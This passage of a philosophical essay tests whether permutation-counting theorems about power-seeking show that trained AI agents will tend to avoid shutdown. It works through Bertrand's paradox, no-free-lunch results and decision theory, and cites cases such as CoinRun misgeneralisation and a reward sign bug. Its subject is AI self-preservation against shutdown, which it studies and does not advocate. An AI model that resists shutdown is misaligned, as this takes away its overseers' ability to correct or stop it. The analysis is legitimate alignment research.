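All three rows are about the same cubes, and we know no more about side than about area or volume.

The same fractions appear as orbit counts. This version of the puzzle doesn't come from a published source. Suppose an agent can choose its cube and assigns a different utility to each unit of the scale. The scale has two units if it measures side length, four if it measures area and eight if it measures volume. The small cubes always occupy one unit, so when we permute the utilities, the small cubes get the highest utility in 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of the orbit, respectively.

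The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical case in 1888. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? It is longer exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, goes through three ways of working out the answer:

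- If each end of the chord is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, the answer is 1/3. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer only if its other end falls in the arc opposite.
- If the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, the answer is 1/2, because half of the possible distances are less than half a radius.
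- If the midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. A theorem in *The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further, showing that indifference allows any answer from 0 to 1. Indifference requires only that the distribution of chords stay the same when the circle rotates. A rotation never changes a chord's length, so this requirement doesn't limit how common long chords are. The Pac-Man count has the same weakness if the only permutation allowed swaps cherry and apple, because that swap never changes the ghost's utility.

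### Letting the symmetries decide

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question has an answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he imagines someone throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's size, its exact position or the direction from which we look at it. Jaynes argues that if the question has an answer, the answer can't depend on any of these, so each omission gives a symmetry that the distribution must have.

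1. Because the direction doesn't matter, the density of midpoints can depend only on their distance from the centre.
2. Because the size doesn't matter, the probability that the midpoint lies within distance r of the centre of a circle of radius R must be (r/R)^q for some positive number q. This rules out the answer 1/3. The probability of a long chord is now (1/2)^q, which can still be anything between 0 and 1.
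3. Because the position doesn't matter, two observers who look at slightly shifted circles must assign the same probability to the same straws. This is possible only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

A larger group of symmetries gives a more definite result, as it does with permutations of goals. Jaynes also tested his prediction. He and a colleague stood and threw broom straws at a 5-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords matched the prediction closely.

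Critics reply that Jaynes chose the symmetries when he chose the straws. Shackel points out that a straw lying across one circle also lies across neighbouring circles, and that step 3 depends on this. Nothing in Bertrand's question links the chords of one circle to those of another. According to *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), Jaynes's own principle can also yield Bertrand's two other answers. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), a response to Shackel, ties the symmetry to the object that someone throws. Throwing a stick gives a probability of 1/2. Two pebbles that land independently on the circumference give the calculation with random ends, and so 1/3, while one pebble that lands inside the circle gives the calculation with a random midpoint, and so 1/4. The paper concludes that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size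 out of nothing", and that it is largely a matter of taste whether this solves the paradox or shows that Bertrand's question is incomplete.

Jaynes admitted that he couldn't apply his method to every problem. In his example, a mixture is at least half wine, and the question is how likely it is to be at least three quarters wine. He thought this problem leaves so many things unspecified that no distribution has all the required symmetries.

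The cube factory, which he doesn't discuss, runs into similar trouble. We could treat side, area and volume alike by making the logarithm of the side uniform, since the logarithms of area and volume are then uniform too. But this gives every halving of the side the same probability, and if cubes can be arbitrarily small there are infinitely many halvings, so the probabilities can't add up to 1. They can if there is a smallest cube, but then the answer depends on its size. Whether we measure side, area or volume, the answer is 1/2 if the minimum side is 0.5 centimetres and 2/3 if it is 0.25 centimetres. Someone therefore has to find out how small the cubes can be, because we can't derive that from ignorance.

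Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, trace the problem to relabelling. They define the uniform distribution, or Haar measure, as the one that a group of symmetries leaves unchanged, and show that relabelling the possibilities need not turn one uniform distribution into another. In the factory, labelling the cubes by volume turns a uniform distribution over sides into one concentrated on small volumes. The small cubes still have probability 1/2. We get 1/8 only if we also require the distribution to be uniform over volumes. Gyenis and Rédei therefore deny that Bertrand refuted the principle of indifference, but they also argue that no version of the principle can establish that its probabilities are descriptively accurate or predictively successful.

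This diagnosis needs care for finite lists of outcomes, because a one-to-one relabelling of a finite list always preserves the uniform distribution. Renaming the ghost and the fruits therefore changes nothing. The Pac-Man verdict changes when we split or merge outcomes, which is not a one-to-one relabelling.

### From a count to a probability

"Four of the six variants of this goal favour survival" is a statement about a set, like "three of the numbers from 1 to 6 are even". It assigns no probabilities, so it doesn't use the principle of indifference. Counts from different lists don't contradict one another either, because they are about different sets of goals. The Pac-Man lists with three and six outcomes give opposite majorities, and both counts are correct. The three answers about the cube factory do conflict, because they give different probabilities for the same event.

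This conflict affects the retargetability theorems when someone uses them to conclude that a particular agent will probably avoid dying. If a distribution gives all members of an orbit equal weight, the proportion of members for which the agent survives is also the probability that it survives. But if our only argument for equal weights is that we know no reason to expect one variant over another, we are relying on the principle of indifference. Tarsney explicitly relies on it, but equal weights give survival a probability of 2/3 on one Pac-Man list and 1/3 on the other, and our ignorance gives us no reason to choose either list over the other.

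We can also get any other fraction. For example, listing 37 ways of surviving and 63 ways of dying gives survival a probability of 37/100. Choosing a list is in effect choosing weights. If we weight the 720 variants on the six-outcome list equally, the ghost, the cherry and the apple get the highest utility in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. We could have assigned those weights directly to the three outcomes without mentioning screens.

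Being indifferent between lists as well doesn't solve the problem, because we can also weight the lists in many ways. Shackel makes this argument about chords. He considers averaging over all the distributions that might be right, which he calls "meta-indifference", and argues that it leads to a regress because the average needs weights of its own. In Pac-Man, even equal weights give an average that depends on which lists we include. The original list, the list with four ghost screens and two fruits, and the list with one ghost and one fruit give survival 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2, for an average of 1/2. Adding the list with four ghost screens and one fruit, which gives 1/5, lowers the average to 17/40.

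Equal weights are sufficient for a forecast but not necessary. Suppose that at least n times as many variants favour survival as favour death, and that no variant that favours death is more than r times as probable as any variant that favours survival. The odds of survival are then at least n to r. (This bound is not in any of the papers.) If n is 2, the forecast holds as long as r is below 2. If n is very large, the forecast seems to hold under almost any weighting.

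In Turner's webcam example, weighting goals by simplicity can cancel survival's numerical advantage. If a goal gives utility 1 to one observation history and 0 to every other, one of its variants favours dying and 10¹⁹⁶ favour surviving. A simplicity weighting halves a goal's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. The dead history takes only a few words to describe ("the screen never changes again"), while an arbitrary surviving history takes about 651 bits. Since 2⁶⁵¹ is about 10¹⁹⁶, nearly all the surviving histories together weigh roughly as much as the single dead one. Survival may still come out ahead, because some surviving histories also have short descriptions, but its lead no longer depends on the number 10¹⁹⁶.

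### What a real agent adds

Bertrand's question doesn't specify how the chord is picked, but a real factory has machinery that bears on which quantity to treat as uniform. If the factory cuts rods to a random length to make the edges, a uniform distribution over side length may be right. If it pours a random amount of metal into an adjustable mould, volume is a better candidate. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends indifference in this spirit, provided we apply it where the randomisation occurs.

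A physical agent likewise has properties that we can investigate. Its encoding may limit which differences its rewards can depend on, and its training makes some goals more likely than others. Shackel regards empirical versions of the chord problem as irrelevant, since the principle of indifference was supposed to apply even when we don't know how someone picks the chord. That objection is fair in a debate about the principle, but it has less force here, because someone who wants to know whether a particular robot will resist being switched off doesn't need an answer for random choice in general.

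However, the facts may determine the list without determining the weights. If a program stores one reward for the ghost, one for the cherry and one for the apple, there are six ways to arrange three different rewards, but the programmer may not be equally likely to choose each one. If we know enough about the programmer to assign the weights, we no longer need the principle of indifference. Van Fraassen made this objection to people who resolve Bertrand's paradox by asking which quantity is uniform. In a passage that Shackel quotes, he says the principle's whole function was to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one.

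Jaynes explained why his straws behaved as he predicted. He granted that a very precise machine could throw straws to produce any distribution of chords on a given circle, but his prediction is for throwers who can't aim that well. Any distribution other than his would differ from one circle on the floor to the next, and producing such differences takes skill. He treats cards the same way. The problem of dealing a poker hand doesn't mention the deck's original order, so the answer must be the same under all 52! permutations of it. If the hands do depend on the original order, we say that nobody shuffled the cards properly.

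Training an agent is unlike shuffling cards because designers try to hit a small set of good goals, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and have at least some success. An orbit count would be a good forecast if designers had so little control that every variant of a goal was equally likely to result. The shuffling comparison suits Krakovna and Kramar's setting better, because they permute only the rewards of states that the agent never visits in training, where designers have less control. But even there, the learning algorithm has tendencies that can make some variants more likely than others without the designers intending it.

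Philosophers disagree about whether the paradoxes refute the principle of indifference, and *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* names writers on both sides. The answer affects forecasts that rely on equal weights without evidence for them, but not the retargetability theorems.

### A precedent in optimisation

Researchers who study search algorithms have already had a version of this argument. Their algorithms look for a good point in a finite set of inputs and learn the value of each point by trying it. In 1997 Wolpert and Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all search algorithms that never try the same point twice perform equally well on average over all possible functions from inputs to values. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) then showed that the theorem holds for a smaller set of functions exactly when the set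 is *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set gives a function in the set.

The six rows of the Pac-Man table are closed under permutation. The ghost, the cherry and the apple can be treated as three boxes containing the numbers 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Whichever box an algorithm opens first, it finds the 10 in two of the six rows, so no order of opening boxes is better than any other. The 10 is in one of the two fruit boxes in four of the six rows, so a majority of rows favor survival. Both results hold because the 10 is in each box equally often.

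Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, proved that every closed set consists of whole orbits and used this to calculate how common closed sets are. For example, the 256 functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight three-bit strings form nine orbits, one for each possible number of strings assigned a 1. So only 2⁹ − 1, or 511, of the 2²⁵⁶ − 1 non-empty sets of functions are closed. This fraction is about 10⁻⁷⁴, and it shrinks as the number of inputs or values grows.

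Concluding that Θ, the set of allowed goals, is almost certainly not closed either would mean treating every set of functions as equally likely, which is another use of the principle of indifference. Igel and Toussaint state this assumption and then ask whether the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice.

Their reason for doubting it, which doesn't depend on counting sets, is that in most practical problems only some inputs are neighbours, and a function's value can change only so much between neighbours. Suppose the highest and lowest values of some function in the set differ by more than this limit. Shuffling its inputs so that those two values land on neighbours produces a function that breaks the limit. The new function isn't in the set, so the set isn't closed under permutation.

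Goals may well have this kind of structure, since an agent that values one future highly will often value similar futures highly too. Suppose Θ contains only Pac-Man goals under which the cherry and the apple differ in utility by at most 5. (This example is not from Igel and Toussaint.) Of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, this excludes the two in which the ghost has utility 5, because one fruit then has 10 and the other 0. Both excluded arrangements favour survival. The remaining four are split evenly between survival and death, so survival no longer has a majority. No single permutation turns both death goals into survival goals that are still in Θ, so the agent is no longer retargetable within Θ.

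Breaking closure doesn't always weaken the case for survival. If Θ lacked only one of the two arrangements that favour death, survival would lead by 4 to 1 instead of 4 to 2. Turner and Tadepalli require only that Θ contain the permuted versions of the settings that favour A, not that it be closed. Igel and Toussaint give a similar warning about search. If a set isn't closed, some algorithms will differ on some measure of performance, but we can't tell from this which algorithm does better or by how much.

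No-free-lunch theorems in optimisation also depend on how functions are weighted. In Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, equal average performance requires a set of functions that is closed under permutation and in which every function is equally likely. The paper also extends the theorem to non-uniform distributions. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) describes the crucial assumption as a "(block) uniform" distribution. If the blocks are orbits, this assumption turns an orbit count into a probability. *Beyond No Free Lunch* adds that realistic problems are very unlikely to satisfy closure, and that many researchers therefore think no-free-lunch results have little practical consequence.

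Rowe and Vose's *Unbiased Black Box Search Algorithms* works in the opposite direction, starting with a class of problems and defining an algorithm's bias by the symmetries of that class. We can do the same with the four Pac-Man goals that treat the fruits as similar. The only permutations of outcomes that keep this set of goals intact are the swap of cherry and apple and the one that leaves everything in place, and these give no guarantee of survival. Using S_d instead assumes that any utility can go with any outcome, however similar some outcomes are. That is a substantive claim about which goals agents have, and anyone who makes it needs evidence from outside the theorem.

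## What would make one choice principled?

Someone who defends a list of outcomes or a group of permutations needs a rule that would have picked it before anyone did the count. Three cases can test such a rule:

- **The split ghost.** Listing four ghost screens instead of one shouldn't change the conclusion about survival.
- **Dreamland.** A huge network of sheep-counting states shouldn't outweigh the rest of the world just because it is huge, but the rule shouldn't merge the rest of the world either.
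- **Actions against later states.** When every first action except one is fatal, the rule should settle whether to count the actions or the states that follow them.

Seven rules have some claim to be principled. None of them passes all three tests without help from an assumption about goals.

| Rule | Split ghost | Dreamland | Actions or later states | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
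| Separate outcomes only where a difference could justify a preference | passes | passes | later states, with exceptions | some preferences are irrational |
| Count the options on each side | fails | fails | no answer | a finished list |
| Weigh options by their variety | depends on the weights | depends on the weights | no answer | weights for attributes |
| Separate outcomes by natural properties | depends on a cut-off | depends on a cut-off | no answer | agents share our categories |
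| Allow only symmetries of the whole environment | no majority | no majority | no majority | only the environment's shape matters |
| Permute the weights of features | passes if both sides have the same features | passes if the sheep share a feature | whichever the features describe | a list of features |
| Permute only rewards that training leaves open | fails | fails | assumes states | a list of states and a random draw |

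### Differences that could justify a preference

Decision theorists face a similar problem in choosing how to describe outcomes. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Decision theory forbids circular preferences like these. Maurice can reply that staying home is restful when the alternative is Rome but cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, so it counts as two outcomes. He can then rank all four outcomes, with staying home instead of visiting Rome first, then visiting Rome, then mountaineering, and staying home instead of mountaineering last.

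But if Maurice can split outcomes whenever he likes, no pattern of preferences could count as circular. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises splitting outcomes to protect the requirements of decision theory, and cites Broome's warning that this can make those requirements vacuous. A critic who can split the ghost outcome at will could make the retargetability theorems vacuous in the same way.

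In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice is a reason to prefer one way of staying home to another, so Maurice may split "home". A player has no reason to prefer dying with an odd score to dying with an even one, so the four ghost screens count as one outcome. The player can reasonably prefer cherries to apples, so the fruits remain two outcomes and the fraction for survival is still 2/3.

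Broome's rule also merges the sheep in Dreamland, since nobody has a reason to prefer one sheep to another. It keeps a world full of steel separate from a world full of mathematical theorems, as a defender of the retargetability theorems needs it to. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, moving the joystick left is no better in itself than moving it down, so under the rule the outcomes are later states. The rule would list some actions, such as breaking a promise, separately because people can reasonably care about them apart from their consequences.

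Broome's rule limits how finely outcomes are split only if some individual preferences are irrational, which is a strong assumption. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences, such as circular ones, are irrational. But if every individual preference is permissible, any difference between two outcomes can justify a preference, so the rule splits everything. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate Humean by arguing that standard decision theory assumes a description that already captures everything relevant to the agent, and so doesn't determine which description is legitimate. Under that defence, the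 modeller can still split the ghost as finely as they like.

Many people who worry about power-seeking machines agree with Hume that reason doesn't determine an agent's final goals. Bostrom's 2012 paper on instrumental convergence also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Wanting to die with an odd-numbered score is strange, but so is wanting to fill the world with steel. Someone who relies on the possibility of arbitrary goals can't then justify merging outcomes by saying it would be unreasonable to distinguish them. They can predict that trained agents will ignore the same differences that reasonable people ignore, but that prediction needs evidence.

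Small differences cause another problem. Nobody has a reason to care whether a robot stops one millimetre further down a corridor, so neighbouring stopping points should count as one outcome. But repeating this step ten thousand times makes the two ends of a ten-metre corridor count as one outcome, even if one end is on fire. If each millimetre does justify a very slight preference, the corridor contains ten thousand outcomes, which is again too many.

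### From counting options to measuring variety

Economists have tried to measure how much freedom of choice a menu offers. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms:

- *Equal single options:* any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- *More is freer:* two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- *Independence:* adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

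They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks menus by the number of options. In Pac-Man, {ghost} and {cherry} offer equal freedom, and {cherry, apple} offers more than {cherry}, so survival offers more freedom than death. But if we list four ghost screens instead of one ghost, death offers more freedom than survival. Replacing options one at a time shows that any two of the screens offer as much freedom as the two fruits, and adding the other two screens gives death more. The axioms apply only once the options have been listed, so they can't determine whether to list screens or ghosts, or actions or states.

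Pattanaik and Xu saw that independence is a problem when options are similar. A menu with only a train offers as much freedom as a menu with only a blue car. If we add a red car to each menu, independence requires the two menus to stay equal, but a train and a red car seem to offer more choice than a blue car and a red car.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's theory of diversity (2002) discounts similar options. Each attribute A that an option can have, such as being a train, receives a weight λ_A of at least zero. The diversity of a set S is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member of S has:

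v(S) = Σ λ_A, summed over every A that some member of S has.

An attribute counts once, however many members have it. A second car therefore adds only what distinguishes it from the first.

Suppose being dead, being a cherry and being an apple each have weight 1, and the distinctive look of each of the four ghost screens has weight w. Death then has diversity 1 + 4w and survival has diversity 2, so death is more diverse only if w is greater than 1/4. If w is 0.01, the four screens add only 0.04 to death's diversity.

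The formula also connects diversity to counts of goals. We can treat each attribute as a goal that any outcome with that attribute satisfies. The goals that favour survival are those that some fruit satisfies but no death does, and their total weight is v(all) − v(death). The goals that favour death have total weight v(all) − v(survival). Survival therefore has the greater diversity exactly when the goals that favour it have the greater total weight. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking is the special case in which each outcome has one attribute of its own and all the weights are equal.

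So anyone who chooses the attribute weights is choosing how much each goal counts, and the permutation count was supposed to avoid needing that information. The weights matter in Dreamland too. Suppose counting sheep has weight 1, each sheep state adds 0.01, and each of the four room states has its own attribute of weight 1. Dreamland then overtakes the rooms once it has more than 300 states, but it would never overtake them if the individual sheep had weight zero.

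Even the way we attach small weights can change whether death or survival has the greater diversity. Seven yes-or-no details produce 128 ghost screens. If each complete screen has an attribute of weight 0.01, death has diversity 2.28, compared with 2 for survival. If instead each of the 14 possible values of the details has weight 0.01, death has diversity 1.14. The theory of diversity doesn't specify which kind of attribute a trained agent responds to, or whether attributes should describe actions or their results.

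### Natural properties

A critic who lists deaths by odd and even scores seems to be using artificial categories. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how hard it is to say what makes a category artificial. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. We can't dismiss "grue" for having a complicated definition, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

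We can make a grue-like list for Pac-Man. Let X be dying with an odd score or eating the cherry with an even one, and let Y be dying with an even score or eating the cherry with an odd one. With the apple, this gives three outcomes, as many as in the original list. If the player can choose the score, X and Y can each be reached alive or dead. Of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0, two favour survival because they give the apple 10, none favours death, and four favour neither. The new list groups deaths with survivals, without splitting any outcome more finely on one side than on the other.

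Goodman answered that "green" has a better record than "grue" because people have long used it to make successful predictions. David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are objectively more natural than others. On his view, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and others are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. Lewis applied this to desires, saying that when we interpret someone's behaviour, we should attribute to her a desire for a long life rather than a desire that depends on the weekday of her birth and on whether she lives an even number of weeks. A desire to die with an odd score looks like the second kind.

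Naturalness comes in degrees, however, so it doesn't divide outcomes until someone picks a cut-off. If only the properties of fundamental physics count, every atom matters, and we get ofer's branching world again, where every action leaves a trace and there is no longer a majority for survival. If we allow less natural properties, it isn't clear that they help the defender. Inside a computer, whether the score is odd is a single bit, while "cherry" takes more code to define. The angle of a robot's arm is closer to physics than "having left the first room", so naturalness might even lead us to count actions.

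Lewis's advice about interpretation works well for people partly because they share our bodies and upbringing. A trained network may not group outcomes as we do. We can use the idea of natural properties to decide which groupings to look for, but we still need to check how the network generalises to find out whether it uses them.

### Symmetries of the whole environment

The modeller might instead fix the list of outcomes and derive the permutations from the environment. Turner and colleagues say that power-seeking tendencies arise from "certain graphical symmetries" in many decision processes, and that these symmetries occur automatically in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent.

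A symmetry of a whole environment relabels its states without changing which states lead to which. In the Pac-Man example, the ghost is next to the start on the left, while the fruits lie beyond a fork on the right, so a symmetry can swap only the cherry and the apple. That swap doesn't guarantee survival.

The same thing happens in any deterministic environment where shutdown is a dead end. If a symmetry keeps the start in place and swaps two first moves, what follows each move must have the same shape. So it can't swap shutdown with a move that leaves several options open. These symmetries can still produce a majority by counting identical branches. If one door belongs to A and two to B, and all three lead to identical rooms, B has a 2 to 1 majority. But the theorems were meant to show an advantage for moves that leave more options open, and these symmetries never do.

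The rule therefore passes the split-ghost test only in the sense that it gives survival no majority on either list. It also gives no majority to Dreamland over the rooms, or to either the fatal actions or the safe one in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The symmetries in the theorems are looser. As Thorstad explains, they relabel some states so that one set of options becomes part of another. Swapping ghost and cherry qualifies if we compare only the endings and disregard the routes to them. But an agent that receives a small penalty for each step has a reason to treat the nearby ghost and the distant cherry differently, regardless of how it values the endings. Disregarding the routes therefore assumes something about the agent's goals, even though this rule seems to refer only to the environment's shape.

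### Weights on features

Turner concedes that most permuted versions of a realistic goal are implausible, because they assign high and low rewards to states without any simple rule. People usually reward what they can observe, such as points in Pac-Man or a touchdown in football. He therefore proposes permuting the weights of features instead of the rewards of states.

His example is a small grid in which the agent can settle in either of two squares on the left or any of three on the right. If every square has its own reward, his theorem guarantees that going right is optimal for at least half of the permuted reward functions. He conjectures fractional factors that would raise this to 3/5. If the reward instead depends only on the shape under the agent, going left gives access to a triangle, and going right gives access to a circle and a star. For any three weights on these shapes, going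 right is optimal under at least two thirds of their permutations. The tendency to go right in this grid is therefore stronger for the shape-based goals, which are more realistic.

Another set of features can weaken the guarantee or remove it. Turner considers a grid where the features are the agent's two coordinates. If going up leads only to (0, 1) and going right leads to (1, 0) and beyond, swapping the two weights turns any goal that strictly favours going up into one that favours going right, so at least half of the variants favour going right. In a third grid, going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping them makes no difference. If both are positive, it goes right under both arrangements. No general tendency remains. If we also allow permutations that reverse the sign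 of both weights, every goal that favours one side has a partner that favours the other, and the count is tied. (The sign reversals are an addition to Turner's example.)

According to Turner, a symmetry of states carries over to features if relabeling the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then relabeling those. The usual argument then applies to the feature weights. We can use this condition to check whether a given set of features preserves a tendency, but not to decide which features to use. Turner notes that a trivial choice of features can turn a ratio of 1,000 to 1 over raw rewards into 1 to 1. A pair of features that records only whether the agent is alive or dead would have this effect.

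Suppose, for the split ghost, that a reward adds up weights for the ghost, the cherry, the apple, an odd score and facing left, and that we permute the weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. (This example isn't Turner's.) If the player can choose his score and direction however the game ends, those two weights add the same amount to his best version of each ending, so they don't affect which ending is best. Survival is still optimal for 2/3 of the permutations, and the same would be true with a hundred such features.

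If the designer records score and direction only on ghost screens, dying gets three weights and surviving gets one. The three smallest weights add up to 6 and the largest single weight is 5, so all 120 permutations favour death. Two details on one side are enough to reverse a majority completely. Using features therefore protects the majority against details that apply everywhere, but leaves it very vulnerable to details that apply to only one kind of ending.

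In Dreamland, a single feature for counting sheep would keep the network from gaining weight as it grows. Most rewards depend on results, so using features usually means counting later states. But if a robot's designer also penalizes violent movements, the features describe actions too.

Sometimes permuting the weights doesn't affect whether an agent tries to survive. Turner imagines training an agent on a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game of StarCraft II. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and then has no reason to avoid losing. If any weight is positive, a good enough learner stays alive to gather that resource, and rearranging the weights doesn't change this. Whether the agent tries to survive therefore depends on which weights designers are likely to use.

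### Rewards that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar permute only the rewards of unseen states, because training does not determine those rewards. Of the seven rules, only theirs refers to how the agent got its goals.

It still needs a list of states. Suppose there are four unseen ways to shut down and two unseen places where the agent can settle for good, and the discount factor is 0.9, so that settling is worth ten times the reward of a single visit. If the rewards are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, settling is better under every permutation, since even a reward of 2 is worth 20. If they are 100, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, shutdown is better whenever the 100 lands on one of its four versions, which happens in two thirds of the permutations. With only one version of shutdown, the same argument gives settling a guaranteed factor of 2. Splitting shutdown removes the guarantee, although an agent that lives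 long enough to collect repeated rewards is harder to sway than Pac-Man. (These numbers, and those in the next example, are not from Krakovna and Kramar.)

The zero point of the rewards also matters. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, and their shutdown state gives its reward only once. Suppose shutdown and two places to settle have rewards 3, 2 and 1, again with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent avoids shutdown under all six permutations. Subtracting 4 from each reward makes shutdown worth at least −3 and settling worth at most −10, so the agent then prefers shutdown under all six. A designer who penalises every extra second of a task could create negative rewards like these. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem in their results about average reward by making shutdown last forever, since adding the same number to every state then changes every average equally.

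An unseen Dreamland gains weight with every state it contains, so the rule fails that test too. But under this rule, Dreamland's size stops mattering once the agent has visited it in training, because the permutations can no longer alter its rewards. Thorstad's idea of teaching agents about Dreamland would then work by shaping how they value it, and Dreamland wouldn't need to contain many states.

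The rule assumes that goals are defined over states. But training leaves the rewards for actions in unseen situations just as undetermined as the rewards for unseen states, so someone could permute the action rewards for the same reason. The rule therefore doesn't answer the question about *Montezuma's Revenge*.

CoinRun gives some reason to doubt Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. If the agent's rewards for levels with a moved coin had been shuffled at random, it would have headed for many different places, but it kept running to the end of the level. Training didn't determine the rewards for these new levels, but the agent generalised from a familiar feature. This counts against permuting unseen states independently and in favour of permuting a few features that training failed to separate, such as "coin" and "end of the level".

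### Thorstad's inertness objection

Thorstad objects that even if the features, the permutations and the list of outcomes are all reasonable, the count is still "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will choose shutdown. Most permutations of its values would lead it to choose something else, but it acts on the values it has. He thinks the most natural reading of the theorem concerns luck. An agent that accepts shutdown seems lucky, because few permutations of its values favor shutdown and it could easily have had different values if we had built or trained it slightly differently.

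He uses the case of the old lady to challenge the word "easily". With different parents, genes and upbringing, he might in principle have preferred robbing her to helping her, but he doesn't find it plausible that he could easily have turned out that way, however many other crimes are added to the list. He argues that a highly intelligent agent doesn't need anything close to perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, and that the number of terrible things it could do instead plays no suitable role in how it thinks or how it developed.

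A simple model, which is not Thorstad's, shows how much the number of permutations can matter. Suppose an upbringing succeeds with probability 1 − ε and otherwise assigns the values at random. If there are m crimes and one good deed, the probability that the upbringing produces a criminal is ε·m/(m + 1). With ε at 2 per cent, this probability is 1 per cent for one possible crime, 1.5 per cent for three, and almost exactly 2 per cent for a million. It never exceeds ε, however large the majority of permutations is.

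The best reply is that some permutations correspond to changes a designer could make in practice. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that receives a reward of 1 for the starting state and nothing for any other, so it learns to stay put. A programmer could move that reward to the end of the game. They wrote in 2022 that most learning algorithms of the time would fail to find the new goal, but that one that explored well enough would learn to beat the game. They argue that people value learning algorithms because one algorithm can learn many tasks, and they speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals. On this view, the permutations describe settings that people use, and better algorithms respond to more of them.

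This reply is convincing for a handful of item weights that somebody types into a file. It doesn't cover rearrangements of all the screens in a game, which no designer would specify. Even for the item weights, a designer who could enter any order won't choose each order equally often.

Mistakes are more relevant, because designers don't choose them, but which mistakes happen matters more than how many permutations there are. While fine-tuning a language model on human preferences, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Human raters had been giving very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. For utilities of 10, 5 and 0, reversing the sign changes an agent's ranking in the same way as a permutation that swaps the 10 and the 0. But it doesn't favour survival in general, because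 if a designer ranks Pac-Man's death last, a reversed sign ranks it first.

The number of bad options could still matter if the agent learns its attitude to each one separately. Suppose each crime has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of becoming attractive to the agent. The chance that at least one becomes attractive is then about 1.5 per cent for three crimes and about 39 per cent for a hundred, so Thorstad's longer list of crimes does make trouble more likely. If a single attitude, such as concern for other people, governs all of them, the errors occur together and adding crimes makes little difference. Thorstad's example is persuasive because people seem to work mostly this way.

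Evidence could help decide which model fits a trained agent. Researchers could change the settings that designers actually vary, retrain the agent and record whether its behaviour changes to match. This would test Turner and Tadepalli's prediction that better algorithms are more retargetable. To estimate ε, researchers would also need to measure how often training misses its target without deliberate changes to the settings. And they would have to train many agents and offer each one several unfamiliar, tempting bad options. If the same few agents took all of them, the failures would have a common cause, and a long list of bad options would add little risk. If different agents took different ones, a long list would be a reason for concern.

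## Which convergence claims do not depend on the count?

Suppose the ghost on Pac-Man's left is as deadly as before, but a second ghost now waits beside the fruit on the right. If the outcomes are dead, cherry and apple, a player who goes left can only end up dead, while a player who goes right can reach any of the three. Even a player who most wants to be dead can go right and walk into the second ghost. Going right is therefore at least as good as going left under every utility function, and proving this doesn't require permuting utilities.

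In this game the larger set *includes* the smaller one. The retargetability theorems require only that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, which is a weaker condition. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues' idea of having more options also covers literal inclusion, but their conclusion about shutdown depends on the copy, because an agent that has entered a room can no longer reach the shutdown state.

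Inclusion holds for any group of permutations. For an agent that maximises utility, no setting favours going left, so N_A is zero in every orbit and N_B ≥ n · N_A is true for any n. This is true even if the orbit contains only ties, so a large n here does not show that any setting favours going right.

### Merging keeps inclusion, splitting can break it

If going right lets a player reach every listed outcome that going left does, this remains true after any outcomes are merged, because he can reach a merged outcome whenever he can reach one of its parts. However, merging can reduce a strict advantage to a tie. For example, if "game over" is the only outcome listed, both directions are equally good.

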